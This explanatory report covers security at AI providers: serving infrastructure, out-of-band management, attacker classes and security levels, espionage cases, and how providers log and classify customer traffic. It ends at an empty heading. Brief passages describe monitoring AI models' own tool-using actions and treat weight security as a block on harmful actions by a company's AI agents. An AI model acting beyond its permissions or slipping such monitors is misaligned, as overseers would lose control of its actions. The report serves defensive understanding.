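# Security of AI Provider Infrastructure: Logging, Monitoring, Probing and Management by Physical Access Only

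## How an AI provider's infrastructure is arranged

An AI provider is a company that runs AI models on servers and sells access to them over a network. Customers send questions, documents or pictures, and the models return answers. The models stay on the provider's servers. A model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the provider. The provider also has its customers' conversations, the passwords and keys to its own systems, unpublished research and a lot of expensive hardware.

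The security of this infrastructure depends on who can reach which machine, and by what route. Customers' requests arrive by one route. Engineers use other routes to schedule work, install software and restart broken servers. These routes carry far less traffic, but they give much more control over the machines.

### The path of a request

A prompt first reaches a gateway at the edge of the provider's network. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the gateway as a central control point between outside applications and the models. It sends each request to a suitable server, limits how fast each customer can send requests, filters content, and counts tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate. It is also a natural place to record prompts and responses.

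The inference server, the software that runs the model, sits behind the gateway. In NVIDIA's published design for cloud companies, the platform authenticates the call, applies the provider's policies and picks the machines to use. NVIDIA's *Architecture Flow* describes the next steps in Dynamo, the company's serving software. A front end checks the request and splits the text into tokens. A router then chooses a "prefill" worker, which processes the prompt and builds the *KV cache*, a store of intermediate results that the model would otherwise recompute for every new token. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding. In large services, prefill and decoding may run on different machines, and the cache, which is the customer's prompt in processed form, travels between them.

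Accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do many calculations in parallel, do the arithmetic. Producing a token can require loading both the weights and the KV cache, so accelerators have very fast memory in the same package. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* describes a server in the GB300 line with four GPUs and a total of about 1.15 terabytes of this memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, so one server can hold a complete copy of a very large model. Larger models are spread over several servers.

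That copy is unencrypted in memory, at least on conventional hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the computation multiplies inputs by weights directly, so it needs both in readable form, and that methods for calculating on encrypted numbers are not yet practical at this scale. Before the weights are loaded into memory, the provider can keep them encrypted in cloud storage and in transit, with the key in a separate key management system that releases it only to authorised software.

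The answer goes back out through the gateway. The request may leave behind a log of the prompt and reply, cached data for reuse, and performance records that NVIDIA's design links to the customer, the model endpoint and the individual GPU. Guo and Tomlinson warn that remnants of a customer's data can also stay in the accelerator's memory, where the next customer on the same chip may be able to read them if the operator does not clear the memory properly between jobs.

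### Four zones and three planes

NIST's draft came out in July 2026, and its comment period closed on 25 September. It is voluntary for private companies. Guo and Tomlinson divide the data centre into four zones, a scheme they carry over from scientific supercomputers:

- The access zone holds the gateway, the login services for users and administrators, and the machines that move data in and out.
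- The computing zone holds the accelerator servers and the fast networks that join them.
- The data storage zone holds training data, saved models and other files.
- The management zone holds the job schedulers, the identity system, and the tools for monitoring and auditing.

Engineers also sort the same equipment by the purpose of its traffic. The *data plane* carries customers' requests to the model and returns the answers. The *control plane* is the software that schedules jobs, grants permissions and deploys code across the servers. The *management plane* consists of the interfaces and networks for administering the hardware's power, consoles and firmware (the low-level software built into a device).

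Guo and Tomlinson divide the infrastructure into zones rather than planes, and the two divisions only partly match. The data plane runs through the access, computing and storage zones. Most of the control plane is in the management zone, but some of its software runs on every server it directs. The management plane is harder to assign to a zone, because its controllers are inside the servers of the computing and storage zones, while the network that reaches them leads back to the management zone.

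An intruder in the management *zone* might hold a scheduler account, which can start jobs and push code, or have a path to the hardware controllers, which can alter a server before its operating system starts. Reinstalling the operating system may remove the effects of a malicious job, but not necessarily those of malicious firmware. Some cloud companies insist on keeping the two planes separate, and NVIDIA cites that demand in explaining why its GB200 switch trays have their own management controller.

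### In-band and out-of-band management

An administrator using *in-band* management logs in to a server through its operating system, over the same connections that carry the production work. This fails when the operating system crashes or someone misconfigures the production network, which is often when an administrator needs to get in. *Out-of-band* management avoids this problem by using a separate channel. Cisco's *NextGen Out-of-Band Data Center Management Network with EVPN VXLAN* defines an out-of-band network as a physically separate one, though some operators run both networks on the same equipment and separate the traffic in software.

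NVIDIA's data centre design has four networks. One carries customer and storage traffic, one links GPUs across racks, one links GPUs within a rack, and an out-of-band "secure management network" is used to configure the whole site. Each server's management link runs at one gigabit per second, compared with hundreds of gigabits for the others, but at full speed it would still carry a terabyte in about two and a quarter hours.

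This link connects to the server's *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that works independently of the operating system. An administrator can use it remotely to restart the machine, change its start-up settings and replace its firmware, even when the operating system is off.

A large site can have tens of thousands of BMCs. NVIDIA's *Site Reference Architecture* reserves a management address for each server's BMC. It reserves two more for each data processing unit, a network card with a computer on board, because the card's operating system and its own BMC each need one. A GB200 server has two of these cards and therefore three BMCs. A rack contains 18 of these servers and nine switch trays, each with its own BMC, for a total of 63 BMCs for 72 GPUs. The largest site in NVIDIA's design has 64 blocks of up to 1,152 GPUs each. On these figures, it would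 have more than 64,000 BMCs, and any rule that requires a person to go to the machine would have to work at that scale.

NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, part of its requirements for AI clouds, calls for a dedicated, restricted network for BMCs, with no direct access from the internet or the general office network. Administrators must connect through a hardened intermediate server, called a "jump host". This limits access considerably, but anyone who gains control of the jump host and has a working login can still get in over the network.

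### What an attacker could want, and where it is

The table sets out the main assets and the ways in which each plane touches them.

| Asset | Where it sits | How the planes reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Storage, usually in encrypted form; accelerator memory while the model runs; snapshots from training | The data plane loads and uses them; the control plane governs access to files and keys; the management plane reaches the servers underneath |
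| Customer data and logs | Gateway, server memory and KV cache during a request; log storage afterwards | The data plane carries the data; the control plane decides who may read the logs; the management plane reaches the machines that hold both |
| Credentials | Key management and identity systems; secret stores; accounts on the BMCs themselves | The control plane issues and checks most of them; the management plane often has its own set |
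| Research secrets | Code, training data, model designs and experiment results, partly on office systems outside the data centre | Mainly the control plane, through staff accounts; the management plane where the material sits on managed servers |
| Computing power | Accelerators and the networks between them | The data plane uses it; the control plane allocates it; the management plane can switch it off |

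An ordinary request does not return the weights, but a customer can send queries in bulk and train a cheaper imitation on the answers, which Guo and Tomlinson call a distillation attack. An attack through the control plane can reach the original weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud company. Encrypting the stored weights then gives little protection, because the same account controls who may use the key. For this reason, credentials may matter more than anything else in the table, although they have no value of their own.

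Copies of the weights also exist outside the systems that serve customers. Training runs save checkpoints so that work can resume after a fault, and an early checkpoint of a valuable model may be nearly as useful to a thief as the final version. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. It also identifies management networks and the links between accelerators as areas where existing standards need additions or translation.

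Computing power is open to sabotage as well as theft. Guo and Tomlinson note that a single server failure can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks. Even an intruder who could only turn machines off could therefore cause expensive damage.

### Who controls what

The arrangement is simplest when one firm owns the model, the servers and the building, but often three or more firms share them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a well-documented case because it had to describe its suppliers in a stock-market prospectus. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company gets computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and also uses NVIDIA GPUs that belong to SpaceX. Anthropic's own orchestration software distributes work among the suppliers. The company owns little of the hardware. It spent $482 million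 on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

In the terms of NVIDIA's *NCP Software Reference Guide*, a model company that rents servers is a *tenant*, and the firm that owns and runs the infrastructure is the *operator*. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the operator responsible for everything from the server's underlying operating system down to the physical security of the site. The tenant manages its own applications and decides which of its users can access each service. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a design based on virtual machines in which the tenant never has direct access to the physical servers or the control plane of the physical infrastructure.

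The model company usually runs the data plane and the upper part of the control plane, where it deploys its models and manages its staff's permissions. The cloud host runs the lower part of the control plane and all of the management plane, including the BMCs. If a third company owns the building, that company controls the doors, electricity and cooling. When the model company rents "bare metal", a whole physical server, it also runs the operating system.

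These boundaries are not always clear, even on paper. NVIDIA lists several unsettled questions between the infrastructure operator and the firm that runs the inference software, including who owns the tools that handle faulty machines.

According to Forlini, under Anthropic's newer arrangement, Anthropic Direct, partner firms will secure the land, power and facilities and continue to manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion. This makes Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it, but outside firms still run the buildings day to day and so presumably have much of the control over physical access to the servers.

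Guo and Tomlinson call the result a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights kept safe, and operators need protection from the code their tenants run. Cohere's *Security Model* states that an operator can read anything in a server's memory unless the service uses confidential computing, hardware that isolates data from the operator. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* counts server administrators and storage, network, data-centre and support staff among those with privileged access.

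Operators can give up some of this power. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed to keep its own staff out of customers' workloads and which a third party has reviewed. They add that outsiders generally find such restrictions hard to verify, and that even if a host's staff cannot see inside a virtual machine, the host may still be able to shut it down, copy it or change its security settings.

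NIST's draft covers only part of this chain. According to Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft treats security as a shared duty but places more emphasis on operators than on tenants or model owners. It also leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a separate project. The draft would therefore only partly cover a rule that hardware accept certain commands only from someone standing beside it, because that rule depends on the building's locked doors as well as on the BMC, which belongs to the computing environment.

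A model company that rents the servers holding its weights therefore cannot decide for itself how those servers' BMCs accept commands. It has to get the host to agree to the setting by contract, and then find a way to check it. NVIDIA requires AI clouds to have an independent SOC 2 report on security, availability and confidentiality, but accepts a "type 1" report, which assesses the design of a company's controls on a single date without testing whether they worked over the following months.

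## Why attackers target AI providers and how well defended they are

How much a host's weak controls matter depends on the attacker. Someone who wants free computing time will try a stolen password and move on to an easier target if it fails. An intelligence service that wants one particular model can keep trying for years.

### What each kind of attacker gains

Criminals mostly want things they can use or sell quickly. Stolen logins to large models fit this because the models are expensive to run and the account holder pays for the use. In *LLMjacking* (2024), the cloud security company Sysdig described intruders who used stolen cloud credentials to access hosted models and estimated that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

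Anthropic has also seen attackers use customers' compromised accounts and API keys (the passwords that programs use) against those customers' own systems, staff or clients, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document. An intruder who copied private conversations could also threaten to publish them unless the provider paid.

Even an unsophisticated attack can reach a restricted model. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. The key worked for about two weeks and gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had accessed the weights, so the contractors could use the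 models but not copy them.

Competitors can gain from copying a model's behaviour and from learning the research behind it. Behaviour is easier to copy, since any customer can attempt the distillation attack described earlier. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of the company's models between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs accused of copying its models.

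Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it gathers at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and the copy gets measurably better at high-risk tasks such as coding and cyber-offence. To make transcripts less useful, Anthropic shows customers summaries of the model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text the main model writes between actions. Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what those models learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against people trying to defeat them.

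States have the strongest reasons to want the weights themselves. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, explains that a thief who had copied them would still need enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens for the models of the time. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief avoids that cost, along with the provider's filters, logs and account bans. The provider cannot undo the theft, and RAND found that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly by 2024.

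A state may also want the information a provider holds. Customers' conversations can contain business plans, source code and government work, and the labs' own discoveries can have intelligence value. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. A foreign intelligence service that stole those findings could try to decrypt other countries' secrets before the owners had replaced their encryption.

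Attackers may also want to sabotage a provider, a threat that Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists alongside theft and manipulation. A government whose labs were behind could damage a rival's training run to gain time, or try to alter a model that its adversary's agencies use.

Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow, partly because of its own defences. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that stricter customer checks, limits on zero data retention (where the provider keeps no prompts or answers) and protection against distillation make it harder to misuse a model through customer access. This makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

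### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

Whether a provider is secure depends on who is attacking it. RAND's framework therefore defines five classes of attack, which it calls operational capacities, and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A provider at a given level can probably stop an attack of the matching class.

| Level | Attack it should withstand | Rough scale of that attack |
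|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
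| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

The steps between classes are very uneven. An attack by ten people over six months takes five person-years of labour, while the attack at SL4 takes about a hundred. The budget grows a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5. RAND treats the classes as thresholds along a continuum, so a well-funded gang may have some of the capabilities listed in the table for states.

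These thresholds also date from 2024, when skilled people did most of the work of hacking. *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, cites a December 2026 New York Times report that suspected Chinese hackers got into several US agencies with a tool called Artex. The tool automates attacks and can hit many organisations in quick succession. Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is right, headcount has become a poorer guide to what an attacker can do, because a small group might mount an operation that RAND would have expected only from a much larger one.

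RAND also lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for example through a *zero-day*, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it
- using existing credentials that the attacker has guessed, stolen or tricked out of staff
- undermining the system that controls access
- going around the main security system, for example by finding a less protected copy of the weights
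- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as picking up the signals that electronic equipment gives off
- physical access to the machines
- compromising suppliers or the products and software they provide
- human intelligence, such as bribing or blackmailing staff, or getting an agent hired

An attack on a server's BMC could fall under several of these. A flaw in its firmware would let an intruder run code. An attacker could also steal the credentials for its separate accounts, or use those accounts to bypass the main login system. If the BMC took commands only from someone at the machine, attackers could not use those routes over the network, but they could still bribe a technician or tamper with the server before delivery.

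RAND built the framework on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It generally included a vector if it found evidence of successful use against a real digital system. For some newer attacks, it relied on the judgement of a majority of the experts who commented, and for a few advanced state methods, it relied on several experts' word that non-public cases exist. The experts also estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. The scores are rough averages of these estimates, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so the scores are better read as informed judgement than as measured probabilities.

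The scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, not attacks on a model's integrity or availability, or the misuse of legitimate access. A high rating would therefore be weak evidence that a training run is safe from sabotage, even though many of the same protections would help.

### Why research secrets are harder to protect

A stolen model reflects what a lab could do when it trained that model, while the lab's methods may help a rival build the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods, which include the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five "insight security levels" against the same five classes of attacker.

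One estimate of the value of stolen methods comes from language models built between 2012 and 2023. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. On that trend, a lab that stole two years' worth of methods would get about eight times as much out of the same chips. That assumes the lab could absorb them all, which is doubtful, since knowing a technique isn't enough to make it work in a large training run.

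Weights are easier to defend because they are large and a provider can keep them in a few places. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems as one of its controls, because they make stealing several terabytes slower and easier to notice. Such a limit has to be strict to work alone, since an attacker who spends 30 days stealing a terabyte needs a steady rate of only about three megabits per second, less than many video streams use. The provider must therefore also watch for small, persistent flows.

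The explanation of a training technique may fit on a page, so a bandwidth limit wouldn't stop it from getting out, and an engineer can memorize it and walk out of the building. It also spreads in the normal course of work, through code, documents, chat messages and conversation. RAND observed in 2024 that most staff don't need to read the whole file of model weights, so the provider can give them an interface for using the model without copying it. Researchers, however, need to know what a technique is to develop it.

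The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Even an honest employee may give away too much in a conference talk or a casual conversation. The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing up projects so that fewer people and devices hold all the information. This hinders research, because people often make progress by hearing what their colleagues are trying.

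The first two insight levels are largely standard security practice. The third adds formal data classification, insider-threat programmes, divided networks and checks on suppliers. The fourth and fifth may require isolated facilities shielded against electronic leaks, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communications. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to interfere with daily work more than model-weight security does.

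A lab can protect its weights and its methods to different levels, for instance SL4 for weights and only the second insight level for methods. But it can't protect its methods if it neglects its weights, because the weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

### Evidence of espionage

In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in 2024, reported that the hacker had read employees' discussions in an online forum but had not reached the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government. If they were right, an individual was able to get design details out of a leading lab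 without a state's backing.

In a more recent case, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 who was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. The accusation remains unproven and does not by itself point to a foreign state.

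The alleged method is still relevant to the defences a lab chooses. A microphone in a meeting room would pick up plans and research discussions without touching a server, and it would not show up in the weight storage logs. Anthropic had already said in an earlier version of its safety policy that it would begin sweeping its offices for hidden devices, NBC Miami reported.

Both companies have also been recruiting people who know how intelligence services work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence on state-backed threats, said big technology companies were targets "in the same way" as countries. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, said in June 2026 that hackers affiliated with China had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over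 the previous year. China has historically denied such allegations.

Strider and CrowdStrike both sell protection against the threat they describe, and hiring former spies shows that a company fears espionage, not that it has suffered any. The public evidence that states are trying to break into AI companies is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have stolen a leading lab's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because an intelligence service that had stolen them would have good reason to keep it secret.

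### Where the leading companies stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not independently confirm the report. At that level, the companies should stop most criminal groups but not a determined state.

One critic was willing to be named. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that she considers this well below what a company needs against a country as capable as China.

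Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments. The company said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, a small technology site's account of the Financial Times story. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because an outside reviewer can read policies and interview people but can't easily tell whether a control covers every server or whether staff have found a way around it. A closer inspection might reveal unknown protections or unknown holes.

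Anthropic's own documents give a way to check the rating without relying on the reviewers. The company protects its more capable models under a standard called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. In February 2026, Anthropic said that this standard aimed to protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded three groups:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new combinations of attacks or by compromising an insider
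- around ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attacks using zero-days
- sophisticated insiders

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, it could cover many ordinary researchers and engineers. It might also cover a technician who services the servers at a cloud host, although Anthropic's wording is unclear on this point.

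RAND's SL3, however, includes insider threats, so a company that does only what Anthropic's ASL-3 requires would fall slightly short of it. The two scales don't line up exactly, and Anthropic may have stronger protection than its standard requires. Still, Anthropic's own statement of scope supports roughly the same conclusion as the Financial Times report, and its objection about access does not affect that comparison.

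The position had changed little by August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats weight security as a defence against outsiders and also lists it among the measures that can block harmful actions by the company's own AI agents. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, summarising the relevant appendix, says that sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days remain out of scope, and that Anthropic says neither it nor any other frontier developer currently meets the bar for stopping them.

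Both reports list the same ten controls. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, and users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Only approved devices can reach systems that hold weights. Requests for sensitive operations fail if they come from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. These measures would hinder a thief with one stolen password, but they offer less protection against someone who already controls an approved machine or against two insiders working together.

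In August, Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. It has a good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but outsiders therefore can't tell to what extent the listed protections are in place everywhere.

### Are the labs spending too little on security?

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says AI labs could do much more to protect their models and that the government should require it. She sees a mismatch between how seriously the labs talk about their models' risks and what they spend on security. Anthropic's earlier statements give her criticism some support. Its 2023 *Frontier model security* argued that the strategic importance of frontier models called for security far beyond ordinary commercial practice, but three years later the attackers who make the models strategically important are still out of scope.

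Anthropic replied that no frontier developer meets the bar. That may show it is no worse than its rivals, but they could all be spending too little on security, and they have a plausible reason to. Rosen says better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see, and that these steps could slow model development. A lab that took them when its rivals didn't would risk falling behind, while much of the benefit would go to the public. Money is probably not the main obstacle for a company that can commit to leases on Anthropic's scale.

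The reply is stronger as a claim that the highest security levels are difficult to reach, which makes a lab's failure to reach SL5 weak evidence of neglect. Commercial models have to be online for customers, and RAND acknowledged that this limits how far a provider can isolate them. The highest levels also demand some things a private company can't do, such as running government background checks or reading classified reports on who is targeting it. Rosen herself wants the government to share threat assessments and expertise, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that the top levels for research secrets may be out of reach without state help.

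Brass-Gershovich and colleagues believe that frontier labs can probably start on the third-level measures for research secrets now, within a recognisable corporate structure. SL3, the equivalent level for weights, includes interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it, which would address part of the insider risk that Anthropic leaves out. If Rosen is right that neither company is fully at SL3, they could do some of the missing work without waiting for the government or their competitors. The charge of underinvestment is most convincing here, although it rests on her judgement, two anonymous sources and a comparison of Anthropic's scope with RAND's.

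The companies also have to keep improving their security to stay as well protected as they are now. Anthropic expects attackers to benefit from better models faster than defenders do, and it keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies and whose BMCs it does not control.

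## How providers log and review what customers do

Much of the misuse that providers worry about comes from people who use their own account or a stolen API key to send requests through the gateway like any other customer. To catch them, a provider has to examine customers' prompts and its models' answers, and it usually keeps some of these for a while. The main record is the *abuse monitoring log*, which holds prompts, answers and the results of automated checks. It is separate from the audit logs that track the provider's own staff and systems.

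The log also collects customers' confidential material in one place, where a thief can steal it or a court can order its disclosure. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how much of this material they needed to hold.

### From request to deletion

A provider may store the text of a request as *application state*, which a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file or the earlier part of a conversation. It may also store the text in an abuse monitoring log to find misuse. OpenAI sets different terms for each on its API, which customers' own programs use to access its models. A customer can therefore keep text out of the log while OpenAI still stores it in a conversation until the customer deletes it. OpenAI may also keep the encrypted KV cache on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours to avoid processing the same long prompt twice.

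Automated checks usually run while the customer waits. OpenAI (2025) lists hash-matching and blocklists among its safety tools. Hash-matching computes a short fingerprint of a file and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal images, while a blocklist catches fixed terms. A *classifier* is a model that estimates how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as help with a cyberattack, so it can catch wording that nobody has listed. The provider chooses a score above which the system blocks the answer or raises a flag.

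These checks need the text only for a moment, so a provider can run them even for customers whose data it does not keep. Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms that the company's real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, including traffic from customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Some checks now cover misbehaviour by the model as well as by the customer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors every request in which customers have GPT-6 Astra use outside tools, and that this monitoring takes considerable computing power.

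OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier scores. OpenAI creates these logs by default and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. It keeps no abuse monitoring logs for a few features, including speech transcription.

A flag marks an entry for closer examination by another automated system or a person. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after a flag, and a tamper-proof log that the reviewers can't switch off records every access. The log should deter casual snooping, but only if somebody checks it for unjustified access.

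OpenAI's privacy terms for businesses have allowed outside contractors, as well as employees, to read customer content to look for abuse, under a duty of confidentiality. The April 2026 breach by Anthropic's contractors gives providers good reason to restrict outside reviewers at least as tightly as their own staff.

If the reviewer finds misuse, the provider can warn the customer, block some uses or close the account. As a milder measure, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of "dual-use" requests, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes, from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A security engineer flagged by mistake loses some help but keeps the account.

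Providers delete most log entries automatically. Anthropic deletes retained data from its most capable models after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep. In 2025, its privacy terms allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

### How the terms compare

The largest providers differ in what they store by default and how customers can opt out. The table's entries for Microsoft, Google and Amazon are based on those companies' documentation as of 2025.

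| Service | What the provider keeps for abuse monitoring | Who can read it | How a business can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, answers and classifier results, up to 30 days | Authorised employees and contractors | Apply for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring |
| Anthropic's "covered models" | Prompts and answers, at least 30 days | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Temporary ZDR for eligible businesses, then storage under their own control |
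| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Authorised employees, after a flag | Apply for modified abuse monitoring |
| Google's Vertex AI | Prompts that automated checks find suspicious, up to 30 days | Authorised employees | Pay by invoice, or ask for an exemption |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nothing by default | Nobody, since detection is automated | No action needed, except for models that require retention |

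Microsoft describes the most specific restrictions on its reviewers. They must use hardened workstations and get time-limited approval from a manager each time. For customers who deploy a model in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. Google's policy depends on the product. Its Gemini API, aimed at individual developers and smaller companies, has kept prompts and answers for 55 days.

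Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026. It covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, and their successors up to versions 5.2. Mythos is available only to approved partners, while Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale. The rule changed nothing for most customers, because Anthropic already kept their data. Businesses that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR) had to switch retention on in a particular workspace to use the new models, but could keep ZDR for older ones.

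The rule also applies when a business reaches these models through a cloud company, so Amazon Bedrock customers must now turn on retention to use a covered model. Amazon keeps the retained data, and Google keeps the data from its own platform. An attacker who split a project between accounts at Amazon and Google might therefore leave part of the evidence with each, and the two companies would have to share information to see all of it.

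OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) option has several limits. A business needs OpenAI's approval to use it, and features that rely on saved data, such as stored files and conversations, may still hold the business's text. If the business connects the model to another company's tools, that company's retention terms apply to whatever it receives. OpenAI also scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. US law requires it to report apparent cases, so it keeps the suspect images for manual review whatever the customer's settings.

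Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI's alternative to ZDR, also keeps customer text out of the abuse log but leaves all the storage features working. Under either arrangement, the customer is responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI can also withdraw these privileges for particular models and customers after giving notice. It reserves "Safety Retention" for investigating or preventing severe risks, and under it OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and let people read it. ZDR therefore protects a business strongly in ordinary circumstances but doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will never store its prompts.

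### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider handles a billion requests a day and one in a million is seriously harmful. A classifier that detects 95% of those 1,000 harmful requests catches 950 and misses 50.

Suppose the same classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the almost one billion harmless requests. It would raise about a million false alarms, and only 950 of roughly 1,001,000 flags, or about one in a thousand, would be real. If reviewers spent two minutes on each flag, the provider would need more than 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

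Running a second classifier of the same quality on only the flagged requests greatly improves this if its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| Stage | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one classifier | 950 | About 1,000,000 | About 0.1% |
| After a second, independent classifier | About 900 | About 1,000 | About 47% |

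Eight reviewers could now handle the work, but the system misses nearly 100 harmful requests a day instead of 50, because a request reaches a person only if both classifiers flag it.

Independence is hard to achieve, however. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably wrongly flag the same harmless texts, such as a security engineer's question about malware. If the second classifier wrongly confirmed 10% of the first one's false alarms, instead of 0.1%, about 100,000 false alarms would remain and fewer than 1% of the remaining flags would be correct. The second stage helps most when it uses different evidence, such as the customer's other requests that week.

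A classifier's *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. It depends on how rare the target is as well as on the classifier, so high precision on a test set with many harmful examples may be a poor guide to precision on live traffic. In a November 2026 model card for its classifier of child abuse images, OpenAI (2026) treats precision in live use separately from its offline tests.

### Misuse spread over many requests

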